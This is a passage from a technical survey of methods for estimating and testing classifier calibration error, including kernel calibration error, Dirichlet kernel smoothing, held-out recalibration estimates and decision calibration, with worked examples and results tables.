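| Alternates | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,380 |
| Alternates | 0.05 | 0.0033 | 152 |
| Same everywhere | 0.5 | 0.0111 | 62 |
| Same everywhere | 0.05 | 0.0034 | 145 |

The wide kernel combines evidence from neighbouring predictions, which makes miscalibration easier to detect if they err in the same direction and harder if they don't. The narrow kernel hardly uses neighbours. That matters little with six distinct predictions, but if predictions were spread over a ten-class simplex, almost no pair would be close enough to contribute to the estimate.

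Widmann and colleagues set the kernel width ν to the median distance between predictions, a common rule of thumb, and left the choice of kernel to future research. For an accurate ten-class network, this rule gives a very wide kernel. About 90 per cent of pairs have different predicted classes and lie almost 1 apart, so ν is close to 1. Two predictions that assign the same class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 then have a similarity of at least 0.9. The test therefore mostly compares average residuals between corners of the simplex, and would have little power to detect overconfidence at 0.99 when underconfidence at 0.90 offsets it. T-Cal guards against this sort of cancellation by trying several bin widths, whereas Widmann and colleagues ran the kernel test with a single ν.

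### A number without a scale

A KCE² of 0.0005 means little by itself, because the value depends on the kernel. Multiplying the kernel by four doubles the KCE, and changing its width can raise or lower the KCE. Widmann and colleagues make the same objection and argue that all common calibration errors lack a meaningful unit. This is true of the KCE but not of the L1 error, half of which is an amount of misplaced probability. They propose reporting the p-value instead, which has the same meaning for any kernel.

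The estimators and tests were applied to pretrained networks for CIFAR-10, including ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, using the 10,000 test images. The ECE estimates were of order 0.01 and the kernel estimates of order 0.0001, and different estimators ranked the networks differently. The p-values based on U were zero for every network. Those based on L ranged from about 0.18 for ResNet18 to 0.91 for GoogLeNet, and most of the distribution-free bounds were above 0.99.

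All of these p-values come from the same predictions and test the same hypothesis, so the large ones are due to weak tests. The zeros are good evidence that none of the networks is fully calibrated, which the top-class tests in the previous section could not establish. But p-values don't measure the size of an error, so choosing between the networks still requires a calibration error in interpretable units.

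### Later versions

*Calibration tests beyond classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) rewrites the KCE as a comparison between the joint distribution of predictions and real labels and the joint distribution of predictions and artificial labels drawn from those predictions. Lee and colleagues' two-sample test makes the same comparison but has to split the data. With the KCE, one can compute the average over artificial labels exactly, which removes their noise and leaves all n examples for the real labels. If two labels count as similar only when they are equal, the result is the formula for KCE² above.

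The new form also works when the outcome is continuous, since it needs only a kernel on predictions and another on outcomes. The same work gives an intermediate between L and U that divides the data into blocks of B examples and uses all pairs within each block, which requires computation proportional to Bn. In simulations with ten-dimensional outcomes and between 4 and 1,024 examples, the false-alarm rates approached the chosen 5 per cent as n grew, and the test using blocks of two had less power than the test using all pairs.

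Work from 2025 mostly extends the method to other kinds of prediction. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) covers models that give probabilities only up to an unknown constant, for which averaging over artificial labels can require a long simulation for every prediction. Classifiers don't have this problem, because the average is a sum over K classes. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) covers models that express uncertainty as a set of probability vectors. It starts from full calibration and includes kernel errors among the measures of it.

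*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) addresses the problem of choosing between classifiers more directly. It calls KCE² the joint kernel calibration error and compares it with a measure based on conditional distributions. As the table shows, the joint version depends on where the predictions lie as well as on how wrong they are, so it can rank two classifiers by where their predictions lie rather than by how wrong they are. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten had considered a conditional version but rejected it because its usual definition requires restrictive assumptions and its estimates typically need regularisation, which adds another setting to choose.

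The Julia package CalibrationErrors.jl implements the estimators, and a companion package contains the original tests. Both packages have Python and R interfaces.

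## Smoothing with a Dirichlet kernel

The kernel calibration error has no natural unit because it never estimates r. Popordanoska and colleagues use a kernel to estimate r itself, so they can give the L1 or L2 error of full calibration in the usual units. Their estimate at each prediction is a weighted average of the other examples' labels, with more weight on similar predictions:

r̂(pⱼ) = Σ k(pⱼ; pᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ k(pⱼ; pᵢ), with both sums over i ≠ j.

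The estimated calibration error is the average distance between pⱼ and r̂(pⱼ) over all n examples. If k were 1 for two predictions in the same bin and 0 otherwise, this would be the binned estimate, except that r̂(pⱼ) leaves out example j's own label.

For k they use the density of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard family of distributions on the simplex:

k(p; q) = Γ(1/h + K) / ∏ Γ(qₖ/h + 1) · ∏ pₖ^(qₖ/h)

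Here Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and h is the bandwidth. As a function of p, the kernel peaks at q, and a smaller h makes the peak narrower. If 1/h and all the qₖ/h are whole numbers, k(p; q) is proportional to the probability that 1/h random draws from p contain the classes in exactly the proportions q.

A Gaussian kernel centered near an edge of the simplex puts some of its weight outside, on vectors with negative entries. Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado (2020), in *Asymptotic properties of Dirichlet kernel density estimators*, call this the spill-over problem. A Dirichlet density has no weight outside the simplex, and it changes shape near the edges. With h = 0.01, its standard deviation is about 0.05 for a class with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for a class with probability 0.01. Genest and Ouimet (2024), in *Local linear smoothing for regression surfaces on the simplex using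 Dirichlet kernels*, show that in regression near an edge, an ordinary kernel average has a smoothing error of order √h, while with a Dirichlet kernel the error is at most of order h.

### Five points and two bandwidths

Suppose example A has the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and label 1. To estimate r there, we weight the labels of four other examples.

| Example | Prediction | Label | Weight if h = 0.01 | Weight if h = 0.1 |
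|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 2 | 0.9999 | 0.569 |
| C | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.325 |
| D | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | below 0.0001 | 0.105 |
| E | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 3 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

With the narrow bandwidth (h = 0.01), r̂ is almost exactly the label of B, (0, 1, 0), and its L1 distance from the prediction is 1.40. With the wide bandwidth (h = 0.1), r̂ is (0.325, 0.569, 0.105) and the distance is 0.55. Averaging the distances over all five examples gives an L1 calibration error of 0.89 for the narrow bandwidth and 0.51 for the wide one. If h grew without limit, all weights would become equal and r̂ would be the average of the other labels.

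A's own label has to be left out because it would otherwise have 92 per cent of the weight at h = 0.01, and the estimate would mostly compare each prediction with its own label.

### Debiasing and cost

Even with one label left out, noise in r̂ inflates the estimated distance, as it does with bins. For the squared error, Popordanoska and colleagues drop the products of each label with itself, as in the debiased binned estimate. They also correct for the difference between the expected value of a ratio and the ratio of the expected values. They expand one over the denominator as a geometric series around its mean, estimate the leading terms from sample variances and covariances, and subtract them. For a fixed bandwidth h, this reduces the bias from order 1/n to order 1/n². Neither correction affects the error due to smoothing, which depends on h. They tested the second correction in a two-class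 simulation and used the uncorrected estimator when training networks.

As with the estimator U, the computation grows with n². A test set of 10,000 examples needs about 100 million kernel values, which is feasible.

### Does the error shrink like n^(−1/2)?

Popordanoska and colleagues state a convergence rate of n^(−1/2) that does not depend on K, which seems to contradict the much slower smoothness rates given earlier. They argue that the estimator is a ratio of averages, and that averages converge at this rate. This is correct for a fixed bandwidth h, but the estimate then converges to the error computed from a smoothed version of r. It converges to the true error only if h goes to zero, and as h shrinks, fewer examples have non-negligible weight.

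Genest and Ouimet work out this trade-off, assuming that r has continuous second derivatives, that the density of predictions stays above a positive constant, and that n·h^((K−1)/2) grows without limit. Smoothing then causes an error of order h in r̂, and noise adds a variance of order 1/(n·h^((K−1)/2)). The best bandwidth is of order n^(−2/(K+3)), and so is the resulting error, which matches the smoothness rate for s = 2. Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado found the same rate for estimating a density, and *Dirichlet kernel density estimation on the simplex with missing data* (2026) derives the same two terms when some observations are missing. These three works take the kernel's parameters from the point where they estimate the function, while Popordanoska and colleagues take them from the data point. This difference shouldn't change the orders of the two terms away from the edges.

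The calibration error is easier to estimate than r because averaging over many predictions cancels much of the noise. By a rough calculation, an estimate of the squared calibration error without debiasing has a smoothing error of order h, a noise bias of order 1/(n·h^((K−1)/2)) and a random error of order n^(−1/2). The first two have the same order when h = n^(−2/(K+1)). The table ignores constants and uses n = 10,000.

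| Classes K | Error in r̂ | Error in the squared calibration error | Factor in n that halves the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.025 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Under these assumptions, the n^(−1/2) rate holds for two and three classes but not for more. Debiasing would extend it to five classes. For the L1 error of a well-calibrated classifier, the noise in r̂ enters directly, and the slower rate in the second column applies even with two classes. With ten classes, the bandwidth that balances the two terms is 0.19, almost twice the wide bandwidth in the example.

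The variance and smoothing error also vary across the simplex. The kernel is narrower where a class has probability of order h, so each such class multiplies the variance by a further 1/√h. Near a corner, the variance is therefore of order 1/(n·h^(K−1)), while the smoothing error falls to order h². This suits accurate networks, whose predictions are dense near the corners, but it doesn't help with uncertain predictions, which have few neighbours.

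Popordanoska and colleagues choose h by maximizing the leave-one-out likelihood, which measures how well a density estimated from the other predictions fits each prediction. This criterion ignores the labels, so a bandwidth that suits the density of predictions may not suit r. On three classes of CIFAR-10, it typically gave 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.0001, the kernel's standard deviation is only about 0.005 for a probability of 0.5, so r̂ for an uncertain prediction may come from just one or two labels.

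### The simulations

Popordanoska and colleagues drew predictions evenly from the simplex for K = 4 and K = 8 classes and moved them towards the edges. They sampled labels from these predictions, then made the predictions overconfident by a known amount. With up to 20,000 examples, the kernel estimate converged to the true error for both values of K, while the binned estimates remained poor. The bandwidth given in the published plots is 0.0268.

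The result for eight classes is better than it looks in the table, but it comes from one smooth form of miscalibration. Noise pushes the estimate up and smoothing usually pushes it down, so the two effects may also have partly cancelled. The comparison also put binning at a disadvantage. With eight classes and 10 to 20 bins per class, nearly every example is alone in its bin, and recursive or debiased versions of binning would have been stronger competitors.

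A second experiment used 120 ResNet-56 networks trained on three classes of CIFAR-10. The distance between the estimate from a subset and a reference value shrank at close to n^(−1/2), and the kernel and binned estimates had errors of similar size. The rough calculation allows this rate for three classes. The reference value was itself a kernel estimate, computed from 3,000 test predictions, so the experiment couldn't reveal a bias that remains at that sample size.

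### A penalty during training

Like the MMCE, this estimate changes smoothly with the predictions, so it can be part of a network's training loss. Popordanoska and colleagues add λ times the L1 estimate to the log loss, with λ mostly between 0.001 and 0.2. Computing the estimate within each batch of 64 or 128 training examples lengthens an epoch by about 1 to 4 per cent.

The experiments tested this method on CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets: Kather, with 5,000 images of colorectal tissue in eight classes, and DermaMNIST, with 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes. The table gives the results for two of the four network types.

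| Dataset | Network | L1 error, log loss only | L1 error, with penalty | Accuracy, log loss only | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather | ResNet-110 | 0.335 | 0.311 | 0.840 | 0.860 |
| Kather | DenseNet-40 | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.720 | 0.744 |
| DermaMNIST | DenseNet-40 | 0.573 | 0.366 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
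| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The penalty gave the lowest estimated error in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network. The alternatives were log loss alone, log loss with the MMCE as a penalty, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The test favours the new penalty because the same estimator is used both as the penalty and to measure the error, and because the reported λ is the best of several.

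It is also hard to say how much of these errors is noise. If every r̂ rested on a single neighbour's label, the estimated L1 error would be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, even if the classifier were calibrated. For ResNet-110 without the penalty, twice the error rate is 0.32 on Kather, 0.56 on DermaMNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, close to the estimates of 0.335, 0.579 and 0.133. Real overconfidence would produce the same numbers if the network were almost certain of every prediction, so the estimates can't distinguish noise from overconfidence. The DenseNet-40 result on DermaMNIST is more convincing, because the estimate of 0.366 is well below 0.50, twice the network's error rate.

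The same doubt applies to what Popordanoska and colleagues found about temperature scaling, which sharpens or softens all predictions with one fitted parameter. It raised the estimated error in 11 of the 12 networks trained with log loss alone, and they conclude that it doesn't improve full calibration. But softer predictions have noisier estimates, as the section on bins showed, which could explain at least some of the increase.

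The penalty also reduced binned top-class calibration error, which doesn't depend on the kernel, though it doesn't measure full calibration. On CIFAR-100, this error fell from 7.3 to 3.7 per cent for a Wide ResNet and by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points for three other networks, with little change in accuracy.

### Calibration errors from other proper scores

The estimate r̂ can also replace r in other measures of calibration error. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, do this for every differentiable proper score. Each such score corresponds to a convex function F on the simplex, and its calibration error is the average of the Bregman divergence

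D(r, p) = F(r) − F(p) − ∇F(p) · (r − p).

This is the height of F at r above the plane that touches F at p. If F is the sum of squared probabilities, the divergence is the squared distance. If F is Σ pₖ log pₖ, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the estimated error is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ r̂ₖ(pᵢ) log( r̂ₖ(pᵢ) / pᵢₖ ).

In example A with h = 0.1, the squared distance is 0.15 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.17. The two can differ greatly when a prediction is close to zero. If f gives a class a probability of 0.001 and its true frequency is 0.1, that class adds 0.01 to the squared error but 0.46 to the sum in the Kullback–Leibler formula. The squared error is never more than 2, while the Kullback–Leibler error has no upper limit.

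The calibration error can also be estimated indirectly, by subtracting an estimate of the refinement error from the average loss, which is easy to measure. For log loss, the estimated refinement error is the average entropy of r̂. The direct formula was more accurate in simulations. Both estimators have a claimed convergence rate of n^(−1/2) and bias of order 1/n, but the proof again treats r̂ as an ordinary ratio of averages, which requires a fixed bandwidth. There is no known general method for debiasing estimates of these errors.

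The experiments cover only classwise calibration, where each regression has one dimension. They show that the choice of score can change which recalibration method looks best. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, isotonic regression gave a squared error at least as low as temperature scaling for all 12 networks, but temperature scaling gave the lower Kullback–Leibler error for 11. On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression lowered the squared error of all six networks but raised the Kullback–Leibler error of five, by 12 to 26 per cent. These results are consistent with what the methods optimise, since temperature scaling minimises log loss and isotonic regression minimises a form of the Brier score.

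### Choosing an estimator without knowing the true error

In the five-point example, the bandwidth alone moved the L1 error from 0.51 to 0.89, and nothing in the data says directly which value is closer to the truth. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, found a way to compare estimators by their performance on held-out data. They define a function of two predictions,

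G(p, p′) = (p − r(p)) · (p′ − r(p′)).

When both arguments are the same, G(p, p) is the squared gap at p, so the average of G(f(X), f(X)) is the squared calibration error. For two different examples, the product of the residuals e · e′ has G(p, p′) as its expected value, as in the kernel calibration error. We can observe that product. Estimating G is therefore an ordinary regression problem in which each pair of examples is one data point, and any candidate Ĝ has a risk:

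Risk(Ĝ) = E[ (e · e′ − Ĝ(f(X), f(X′)))² ].

The true G has the lowest risk. Replacing r with an estimate r̂ gives a candidate for G, so we can compute the risk for each bandwidth, number of bins or type of estimator and keep the one with the lowest risk. In the five-point example, the product for A and B is −0.37. A candidate that assumes perfect calibration predicts 0 for every pair, so its squared loss on this pair is 0.14.

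The method learns G from pairs of different predictions but then evaluates it where the two predictions are equal. Gruber and Bach prove that a candidate with the lowest possible risk also gives the correct calibration error if r and the candidate are continuous almost everywhere and the distribution of predictions meets a technical condition. One could instead choose r̂ by how well it predicts held-out labels. Gruber and Bach prefer pairs because G returns a single number, whereas r returns a vector whose length grows with K, although the inputs are high-dimensional in both cases.

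In a simulation with five classes and 500 examples, they varied one parameter of a candidate for G. The average risk over 100 repetitions was lowest at the value where the candidate matched the true G. For real networks, they used 80 per cent of the test set to tune each estimator by five-fold cross-validation and the rest to compute the calibration error. Besides bins and the Dirichlet kernel, they tried two forms of kernel ridge regression, which fits a sum of kernel bumps with a penalty on its size. One form fits the products of residuals, and the other fits the residuals first and then multiplies them. The required computation grows as n³.

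No estimator was best in every case. For top-class calibration, the Dirichlet kernel was often clearly the worst. With a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10, the square root of its risk was 0.137, compared with about 0.061 for all the others, and its calibration estimate was also an outlier. For full calibration, where the comparison did not include bins, the kernel was competitive with the two ridge regressions. The three were practically tied on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the kernel had a root risk of 0.0498 for a Wide ResNet, against 0.0500 and 0.0501 for the ridge regressions, but it was slightly worse than they were for DenseNet-40.

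The estimators may differ in accuracy despite these ties, because most of the risk comes from the randomness of the labels, which no estimator can reduce. For full calibration of DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10, the root risk is 0.0513 with a standard error of 0.0013. If a perfect estimator had a root risk of 0.0513, one that was off by 0.005 for every pair would have a root risk of only 0.0515. Yet an error of 0.005 in the squared calibration error is the difference between perfect calibration and an L2 error of 0.07. Comparing candidates on the same pairs cancels some of the noise, but Gruber and Bach also find that the risk is often not sensitive enough to rank them. It can still be used to identify a badly chosen estimator, such as the Dirichlet kernel for the top class of DenseNet-40.

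## Fitting a second classifier to the predictions

The binned and Dirichlet-kernel estimates put r̂ into a distance formula, so noise in r̂ looks like miscalibration. One can instead use r̂ to correct the predictions and measure how much the loss falls on new examples, where noise in r̂ reduces the average saving. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) proposes this difference as a measure and calls it calibration loss. The difference measures calibration error because of the identity that Berta and colleagues proved for proper scores in *Rethinking Early Stopping*:

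CE = Risk(f) − min Risk(g∘f),

where Risk is the expected loss. The best map g is r, so estimating calibration error becomes a classification problem: predict the label from the K numbers in f(X). Any classification method can do this, and it needs no bins. With five folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the n labelled examples at random into five folds.
2. Train a classifier ĝ on four folds, with the predictions f(X) as inputs and the labels as targets.
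3. On the fifth fold, subtract the average loss of ĝ(f(X)) from that of f(X).
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one once, and average the five differences.

The estimated squared calibration error is the Brier score before the correction minus the score after it. For instance, if a two-class classifier always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.96 but is right only 84 per cent of the time, whichever class it predicts, its Brier score is 0.298. If ĝ returns 0.84 instead, the score is 0.269. The difference of 0.029 is the true squared calibration error, 2 × 0.12².

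The correction raises the loss by 0.048 on each example that f gets right and lowers it by 0.432 on each one that f gets wrong. The reduction in loss has a standard deviation of 0.176 across examples, so for n = 1,000 the standard error of the mean reduction is about 0.0056, and a 95 per cent interval runs from 0.018 to 0.040. With 100 examples, the interval would include zero. The standard error has to come from the paired differences. Treating the two Brier scores as independent would make it almost five times as large, because the same mistakes dominate both scores.

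### Why held-out estimates are too low on average

Take a held-out example with prediction p, and write q = r(p). Since ĝ was trained on other examples, we can treat ĝ(p) as a fixed vector, and the label still follows the frequencies q. By the decomposition of the Brier score, the two predictions have the same refinement term, which cancels, so the expected saving is

‖p − q‖² − ‖ĝ(p) − q‖².

The first term averages to the squared calibration error, and the second is never negative, so the expected estimate cannot exceed the true error. It falls short by the average squared distance between ĝ and r. For other proper scores, the same argument holds with the score's divergence in place of the squared distance.

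The proof fails if one evaluates ĝ on its own training data, because ĝ(p) then depends on the label it is supposed to predict. If all the predictions differ, a ĝ that returns the stored label of each example has zero loss. The estimate then equals the Brier score of f, even if f is perfectly calibrated.

The three-class classifier that returns the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 is a less extreme case. Its squared calibration error is 0.02. Suppose ĝ returns the class frequencies among m training examples with the same prediction. On those same examples, the saving equals the plain binned estimate, which is too high by 0.52/m on average because of noise. On new examples, the same noise lowers the saving by 0.52/m on average, so the average saving is zero when m = 26.

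Reusing the data does little harm when ĝ has very few parameters. In a large sample, fitting one parameter lowers the average log loss of a calibrated classifier by only about 1/(2n) on the data used for the fit. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, uses this by fitting temperature scaling to the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeping the version of the network with the lowest validation loss after scaling. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their lowest values at different times, so the usual rule of stopping at the lowest unscaled loss was a compromise between them. On three image collections, stopping at the lowest scaled loss generally gave a lower test loss after scaling than the usual rule did.

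Berta and colleagues show in *V-ECE* that no estimate of the L1 error is unbiased. Their example is a two-class classifier that always predicts 1/2. If class 1 has frequency θ, the error for that class is |θ − 1/2|. The probability of any sequence of n labels is a polynomial in θ, so the expected value of any estimate is also a polynomial in θ. That expected value can't equal |θ − 1/2| for every θ, because |θ − 1/2| has a kink at 1/2 and polynomials are smooth.

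### A different loss for each prediction

The Brier score gives the squared error and log loss gives the Kullback–Leibler error, but no proper score gives the L1 or L2 error. A proper score's divergence is the gap at q between its convex function F and the plane that touches F at p. If F is smooth, as it is for the Brier score, this gap shrinks with the square of the distance as q approaches p. The L1 and L2 errors shrink only linearly, so F would need a kink at every p to produce them, which is impossible for a convex function.

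*V-ECE* therefore uses a different F for each prediction, with the kink at that prediction. The idea of a proper score that depends on a reference value comes from *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), which deals with sets of possible labels that should contain the true label with probability 1 − α for every kind of input. A classifier predicts from the input whether the set contains the true label. If its expected loss is lower than that of the constant prediction 1 − α, the probability differs from 1 − α for some inputs, and the reduction in loss is a lower bound on the size of the violation.

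For the L1 error, the saving on one example is w · (Y − f(X)), where w contains the signs of ĝ(f(X)) − f(X). For the L2 error, w is the unit vector from f(X) to ĝ(f(X)). This is the test-function formula for calibration error, except that w was learned on other examples and so can't fit the noise in the labels it is multiplied by. The proof of the lower bound still applies, because no w of the allowed size has a larger average product with Y − f(X) than the best one.

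The L1 error is easier to estimate because ĝ only needs to get the direction of each error right. The table shows the expected estimates for different values of ĝ, using the earlier classifier that predicts 0.96 and is right 84 per cent of the time.

| Value that ĝ returns | Squared error (true value 0.029) | L1 error (true value 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.010 | −0.24 |
| 0.92 | 0.016 | 0.24 |
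| 0.84 | 0.029 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | −0.010 | 0.24 |

With K classes, ĝ has to get K signs right at each prediction. A wrong sign lowers the estimate by twice the gap for that class, but wrong signs are most likely where the gap is small, so they tend to lower it only slightly. For the L2 estimate, ĝ has to get the direction of the whole vector right, but not its length.

We need the loss only to evaluate the held-out predictions, so we can compute all these errors from a single set of fitted classifiers. We can also use the same classifiers to compute variants, such as a distance that ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance, or separate measures of overconfidence and underconfidence in the top class.

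### Choosing the second classifier

Every held-out estimate is a lower bound on the true error on average, so a larger estimate is usually closer to it. This gives a simple way to compare choices of ĝ on real data, where the true error is unknown. Berta and colleagues compared ten choices, six for two classes and four for more, using the predictions of eight types of model on 22 two-class datasets and 21 datasets with 3 to 26 classes. They divided each test set, which had between 915 and 10,177 examples, into five folds. They excluded classifiers that seemed almost perfectly calibrated, which left 149 two-class and 150 multiclass classifiers.

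Rank 1 in the table is the largest estimate. The fifth column gives the share of classifiers for which each choice had the largest L1 estimate.

| Classes | Choice of ĝ | Average rank, L1 | Average rank, squared | Largest L1 | Time per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Warm-started CatBoost | 3.15 | 2.82 | 19% | 1.6 s |
| Two | Beta calibration | 3.29 | 3.06 | 12% | 3.1 ms |
| Two | Quadratic scaling | 3.32 | 3.19 | 14% | 3.5 ms |
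| Two | Isotonic regression | 3.52 | 3.51 | 17% | 5.5 ms |
| Two | 10 equal-width bins | 3.67 | 4.02 | 23% | 0.4 ms |
| Two | 10 equal-size bins | 4.06 | 4.40 | 15% | 0.6 ms |
| Three or more | Warm-started CatBoost | 2.01 | 1.98 | 47% | 2.6 s |
| Three or more | Structured matrix scaling | 2.42 | 2.50 | 24% | 106 ms |
| Three or more | Structured vector scaling | 2.74 | 2.61 | 13% | 33 ms |
| Three or more | Temperature scaling | 2.84 | 2.91 | 17% | 9.3 ms |

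Beta calibration and quadratic scaling each fit a logistic curve with three parameters. The two structured methods add a penalised linear correction to temperature scaling. With two classes, the choice of method hardly matters for the L1 error, since even binning usually puts its estimate on the correct side of f(X). For comparison, six equally good methods would each have an average rank of 3.5. The choice matters more for the squared error, and with more classes the CatBoost model is clearly the best.

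CatBoost is a program for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Berta and colleagues found in *CalArena* that such programs recalibrate poorly when used in the ordinary way. A good recalibration map is usually close to g(p) = p, and trees can only approximate even that with steps. The version in *V-ECE* therefore starts from the logits (here, the logarithms of the predicted probabilities) after temperature scaling, so the trees learn only the miscalibration that scaling leaves behind. It uses at most 100 trees, stops adding them when they no longer help, and averages eight such models for each fold. This version is the default because it had the best average rank for every error measured, and its running time of 26 seconds for 10,000 multiclass examples is acceptable when one is only evaluating a classifier.

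### A benchmark with known errors

To measure how much of the true error an estimate recovers, which ranks don't show, Berta and colleagues built datasets in which r is known. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, to between 8,000 and 10,000 predictions and labels separate from the test predictions. They treated the fitted map as the true r and used it to draw new labels for the test predictions. They gave the estimators only the test predictions and these new labels.

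On the multiclass datasets, the median estimate with the CatBoost model was about 70 per cent of the true L1 or L2 error but about a third of the true squared error. For temperature scaling and structured matrix scaling, the corresponding figures were roughly 60 per cent for the L1 and L2 errors and a quarter or less for the squared error. The CatBoost estimate exceeded the true value on at most a tenth of the datasets.

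The Dirichlet kernel estimate was too high in nearly all of them. Its median was more than twice the true L1 error and more than seven times the true squared error. When Berta and colleagues used the same kernel average as ĝ and measured how much it reduced the loss, the median estimate fell to about half the true L1 error and to zero for the squared error. So the kernel average contained information about the direction of the errors, but its noise was large enough to cancel any gain in Brier score. This supports the suspicion that much of the network calibration error estimated with that kernel was noise.

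The CatBoost estimate was also the best at ordering the eight models on each multiclass dataset by L1 error, with a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. With two classes, some upwardly biased estimates ordered the models better by L1 error, since a bias that all the models share doesn't change their order.

The "true" r in this benchmark is a map that one model learned from at most 10,000 examples. It can't contain patterns too fine to learn from that many examples, which may make the task easier than it is with real labels. But Berta and colleagues point out that noise in the fitted map may make it rougher than the real one and so harder to recover. The data are all tabular and have at most 26 classes, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

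### Reading a low estimate

A low estimate may mean that f is well calibrated or that ĝ is too simple to detect the miscalibration. The classifier with the six orderings is an example of the second case. Temperature scaling can't improve its log loss, even with unlimited data, because the best temperature is always 1 when the probabilities of each class are calibrated on their own. Even matrix scaling, which can apply any linear map to the log-probabilities, can't improve this classifier's log loss. Both methods would give an estimate of zero, although the true L1 error is 0.2. A decision tree can separate the six predictions and find the error.

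In other cases one parameter is enough. *Rethinking Early Stopping* considers two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. If a logistic classifier has no intercept and does better than chance on these inputs, temperature scaling gives r exactly.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) includes the restriction on g in the definition of its measure, which is how much a decision maker could lose, under any bounded proper loss, by relying on f instead of the best correction in a chosen family. A value of zero means only that no correction in that family helps. Researchers have used many such families but, according to the paper, had little theory to guide the choice.

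A more flexible ĝ needs more data, and the number of classes matters again. For the squared error, the shortfall is the squared error of ĝ as an estimate of r, so the slow rates for estimating r apply directly. If r is only known to have a bounded slope, 10,000 examples give a shortfall of about 0.01 with three classes and 0.19 with ten, ignoring constants. A classifier whose predictions are all off by an L2 distance of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so with ten classes, a method that assumed nothing more about r would usually fail to detect this error. Starting from temperature scaling helps to the extent that real miscalibration is close to that one-parameter form.

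The fixed-label population from the lower bound on testing is the extreme case, because the labels of other predictions give no information about the label of a new one. Until predictions repeat, no ĝ can be expected to reduce the loss on held-out examples, so the estimate is zero or below on average while the L1 error is at least 1/3. The held-out estimate needs as many examples as any other method to detect this error, but with fewer examples the estimate is too low rather than too high.

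Even with a weak ĝ, the estimate has a practical meaning if ĝ was chosen in advance, because it is the loss that this correction saves on new examples. If someone tries ten versions and reports the largest estimate, that estimate is the largest partly by chance. If f is calibrated and the ten estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.0056, the largest could average almost 0.009. Estimates from the same labels are correlated, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it is safer to choose ĝ on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another.

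## Guarantees limited to subsets of classes, decisions or large bins

The exponential lower bounds apply to methods that must detect every kind of miscalibration. Someone who uses predictions for a limited purpose can accept a weaker guarantee, and for several such purposes the number of examples required grows only polynomially with K.

### Decisions with few actions

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a decision maker who chooses among A actions, each with a known loss for every class. For example, a hospital might choose whether to treat a skin lesion. Given a prediction p, the decision maker takes the action with the lowest expected loss under p. Each loss function therefore defines a decision rule, which assigns an action to each prediction.

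A classifier f is decision calibrated for A actions if

E[loss with a label drawn from f(X)] = E[loss with the real label Y]

for every loss function with A actions and every decision rule that comes from such a loss function. The loss and the rule may belong to different decision makers.

This gives each decision maker two guarantees. First, they can correctly estimate their own average loss. The left side of the equation needs no labels, so a hospital can compute it for new patients before any outcomes are known. Second, no decision maker would do better by using another's rule. Their own rule would have the lowest expected loss if labels were drawn from the predicted probabilities, and the equation implies the same for real labels when comparing the decision makers' rules. Both guarantees concern averages over the population, not individual patients.

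The three-class classifier that returns the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives some users only the first guarantee. The earlier bet wins 1 if class 1 occurs and loses 1 if class 2 occurs. If it costs 0.25, a buyer who trusts f buys after (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where the bet's predicted values are 0.5 and 0.3 and its true values are 0.7 and 0.1. The predicted and true values both average 0.4, so the buyer estimates the profit correctly. But someone facing a price of 0.4 would buy only after the first prediction. At a price of 0.25, that rule earns 0.075 per input, while the buyer's own rule earns 0.05. The classifier is therefore not decision calibrated, even for two actions.

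Zhao and colleagues show that the older definitions of calibration are special cases of their own. Top-class calibration corresponds to decision makers who either name a class or abstain for a fixed loss, and full calibration corresponds to all loss functions with any number of actions.

For a given decision rule, the largest difference between the two sides of the equation, relative to the size of the losses, is

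Σ ‖E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1(the rule picks action a) ]‖, summed over the actions a.

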